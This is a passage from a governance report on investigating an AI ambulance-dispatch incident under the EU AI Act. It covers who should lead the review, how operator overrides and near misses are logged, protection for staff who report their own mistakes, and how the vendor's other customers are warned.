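The European Commission's latest guidance on serious incidents is a draft that covers what counts as one, how to judge causation and when a vendor becomes "aware". The Commission's consultation notice of 26 September 2025, *AI Act*, presents the draft with a reporting template. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still lists it as a draft in *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page that takes the Digital Omnibus into account.

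Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) object in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* that the draft assumes one system, one occurrence and a simple chain from cause to harm. Their main concern is AI systems that react to each other, such as the pricing algorithms that pushed up fuel prices in Germany. A shared operation raises a similar difficulty even with only one AI system. Article 73 already covers indirect harm, so it would apply to the stroke case, but a report centred on the vendor's product could easily leave out the hospital's feed and the missing deputy.

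Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the Omnibus postponed the part of the Act containing Articles 12, 19 and 26, so they apply to ambulance dispatch from 2 December 2027. The date for Article 73 is less clear, because it is in another chapter and artificialintelligenceact.eu still gives 2 August 2026. But the Omnibus also postponed the rules that make a system high-risk, and Article 73 cannot apply to any system until those rules do. That is presumably why Latvijas Banka also gives the later dates for incident reporting.

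### Who should lead the review

Article 73 requires the vendor to investigate its own product. This is practical because the vendor can read the code, but it also lets the vendor judge first whether its product probably caused the harm. Westbay should therefore also hold its own review.

| Who leads | Access | Expertise | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating organisations | Staff, calls and patients' outcomes, but not the code | Strong on the service, weak on the model | May protect managers who bought the tool or cut staff |
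| Operating organisations and vendor together | Everything, if each side shares it | Strongest on both | May agree to blame the dispatcher, who has no seat at the table |
| Independent body | Depends on its legal powers or on the contract | Strong on method, but has to learn the system | Least, if none of the parties appoints or pays it |

An independent review can find what the parties have missed, as when the panel on the NATS failure reported that the supplier's rewrite had dropped a safety check. But these reviews are too slow for Westbay to wait for one before changing a dangerous screen. German investigators took 22 months to report on the Überlingen collision, and the blackout task force took about eight months.

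For most incidents, the two organisations' compliance officers should lead the review together. The vendor replays the case in front of them and answers questions, and the system manager, who approved the settings, gives evidence, but neither writes the findings. If a patient dies or suffers serious harm, or if the two organisations disagree about the cause, an outside investigator takes over the findings while the organisations go ahead with urgent corrections. The contract must give that investigator access to the code, the test results and the vendor's engineers, because an outsider without legal powers would otherwise depend on the vendor's goodwill.

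### Near misses and honest reports

A near miss is an error that could have caused harm but did not. Westbay's operators correctly reject about 12 wrong recommendations a day, or 360 in 30 days. At half an hour each, reviewing them all would take 180 hours. Operators could press one key to give a reason for each override, such as "status wrong" or "crew elsewhere", instead of writing a report. They could also answer "unsure". At five seconds for each of the day's 61 overrides, this would take about five minutes a day for the whole control room. The compliance officers would then fully review any near miss that could have caused serious harm, and any kind that recurs three times in a month. Under that rule, they would probably have found the wrong hospital statuses before the stroke case.

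The log cannot capture errors that people accepted and noticed later, so Westbay also depends on operators reporting their own mistakes. Aviation has long protected people who do this. In the United States, pilots and controllers can report to a confidential system that NASA runs, and the FAA will generally not penalise an inadvertent violation reported within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident. EU aviation law also protects people who report mistakes, except for wilful misconduct or a severe disregard of an obvious risk.

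Protecting people who report incidents can greatly increase reporting. After Denmark passed a law in 2001 to shield people who reported aviation incidents, reports at the country's air traffic control provider rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The rise does not show whether flying became more dangerous or safer. For the same reason, managers should not set a target for the number of near misses.

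Westbay could promise not to discipline anyone for an honest mistake that they report promptly. The promise would not cover intentional harm, recklessness, working while drunk or hiding evidence, and somebody other than the person's manager should decide whether an exception applies. Westbay also has to tell staff that it cannot promise full confidentiality, because a court may order it to hand over a report and an injured patient has a right to know what happened. With only ten operators on duty, removing a name from a report won't hide who was at the desk at 14:05, so Westbay also needs to limit who can read the reports.

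### Telling the vendor's other customers

The fault in the stroke case could affect any control centre with a slow status feed. Suppose 12 of the vendor's 30 customers have one. Those 12 need to know when the error occurs and what to do until the new screen arrives, and they need a test case they can run on their own systems. They do not need the patient's details or the dispatcher's name.

The vendor is the obvious party to tell other customers about a fault, since it knows who they are, but it may prefer to describe the problem as one customer's bad data. Westbay's contract should let Westbay send its findings to the other customers directly. The vendor could have five working days to correct factual mistakes, but no right to block publication. If the fault endangers patients elsewhere, Westbay should send the warning and the temporary remedy the same day, before the review is complete.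 If an attacker could exploit the fault, Westbay can withhold the technical details until a repair is available, but it should still tell dispatchers in other cities that an old hospital status can look current.
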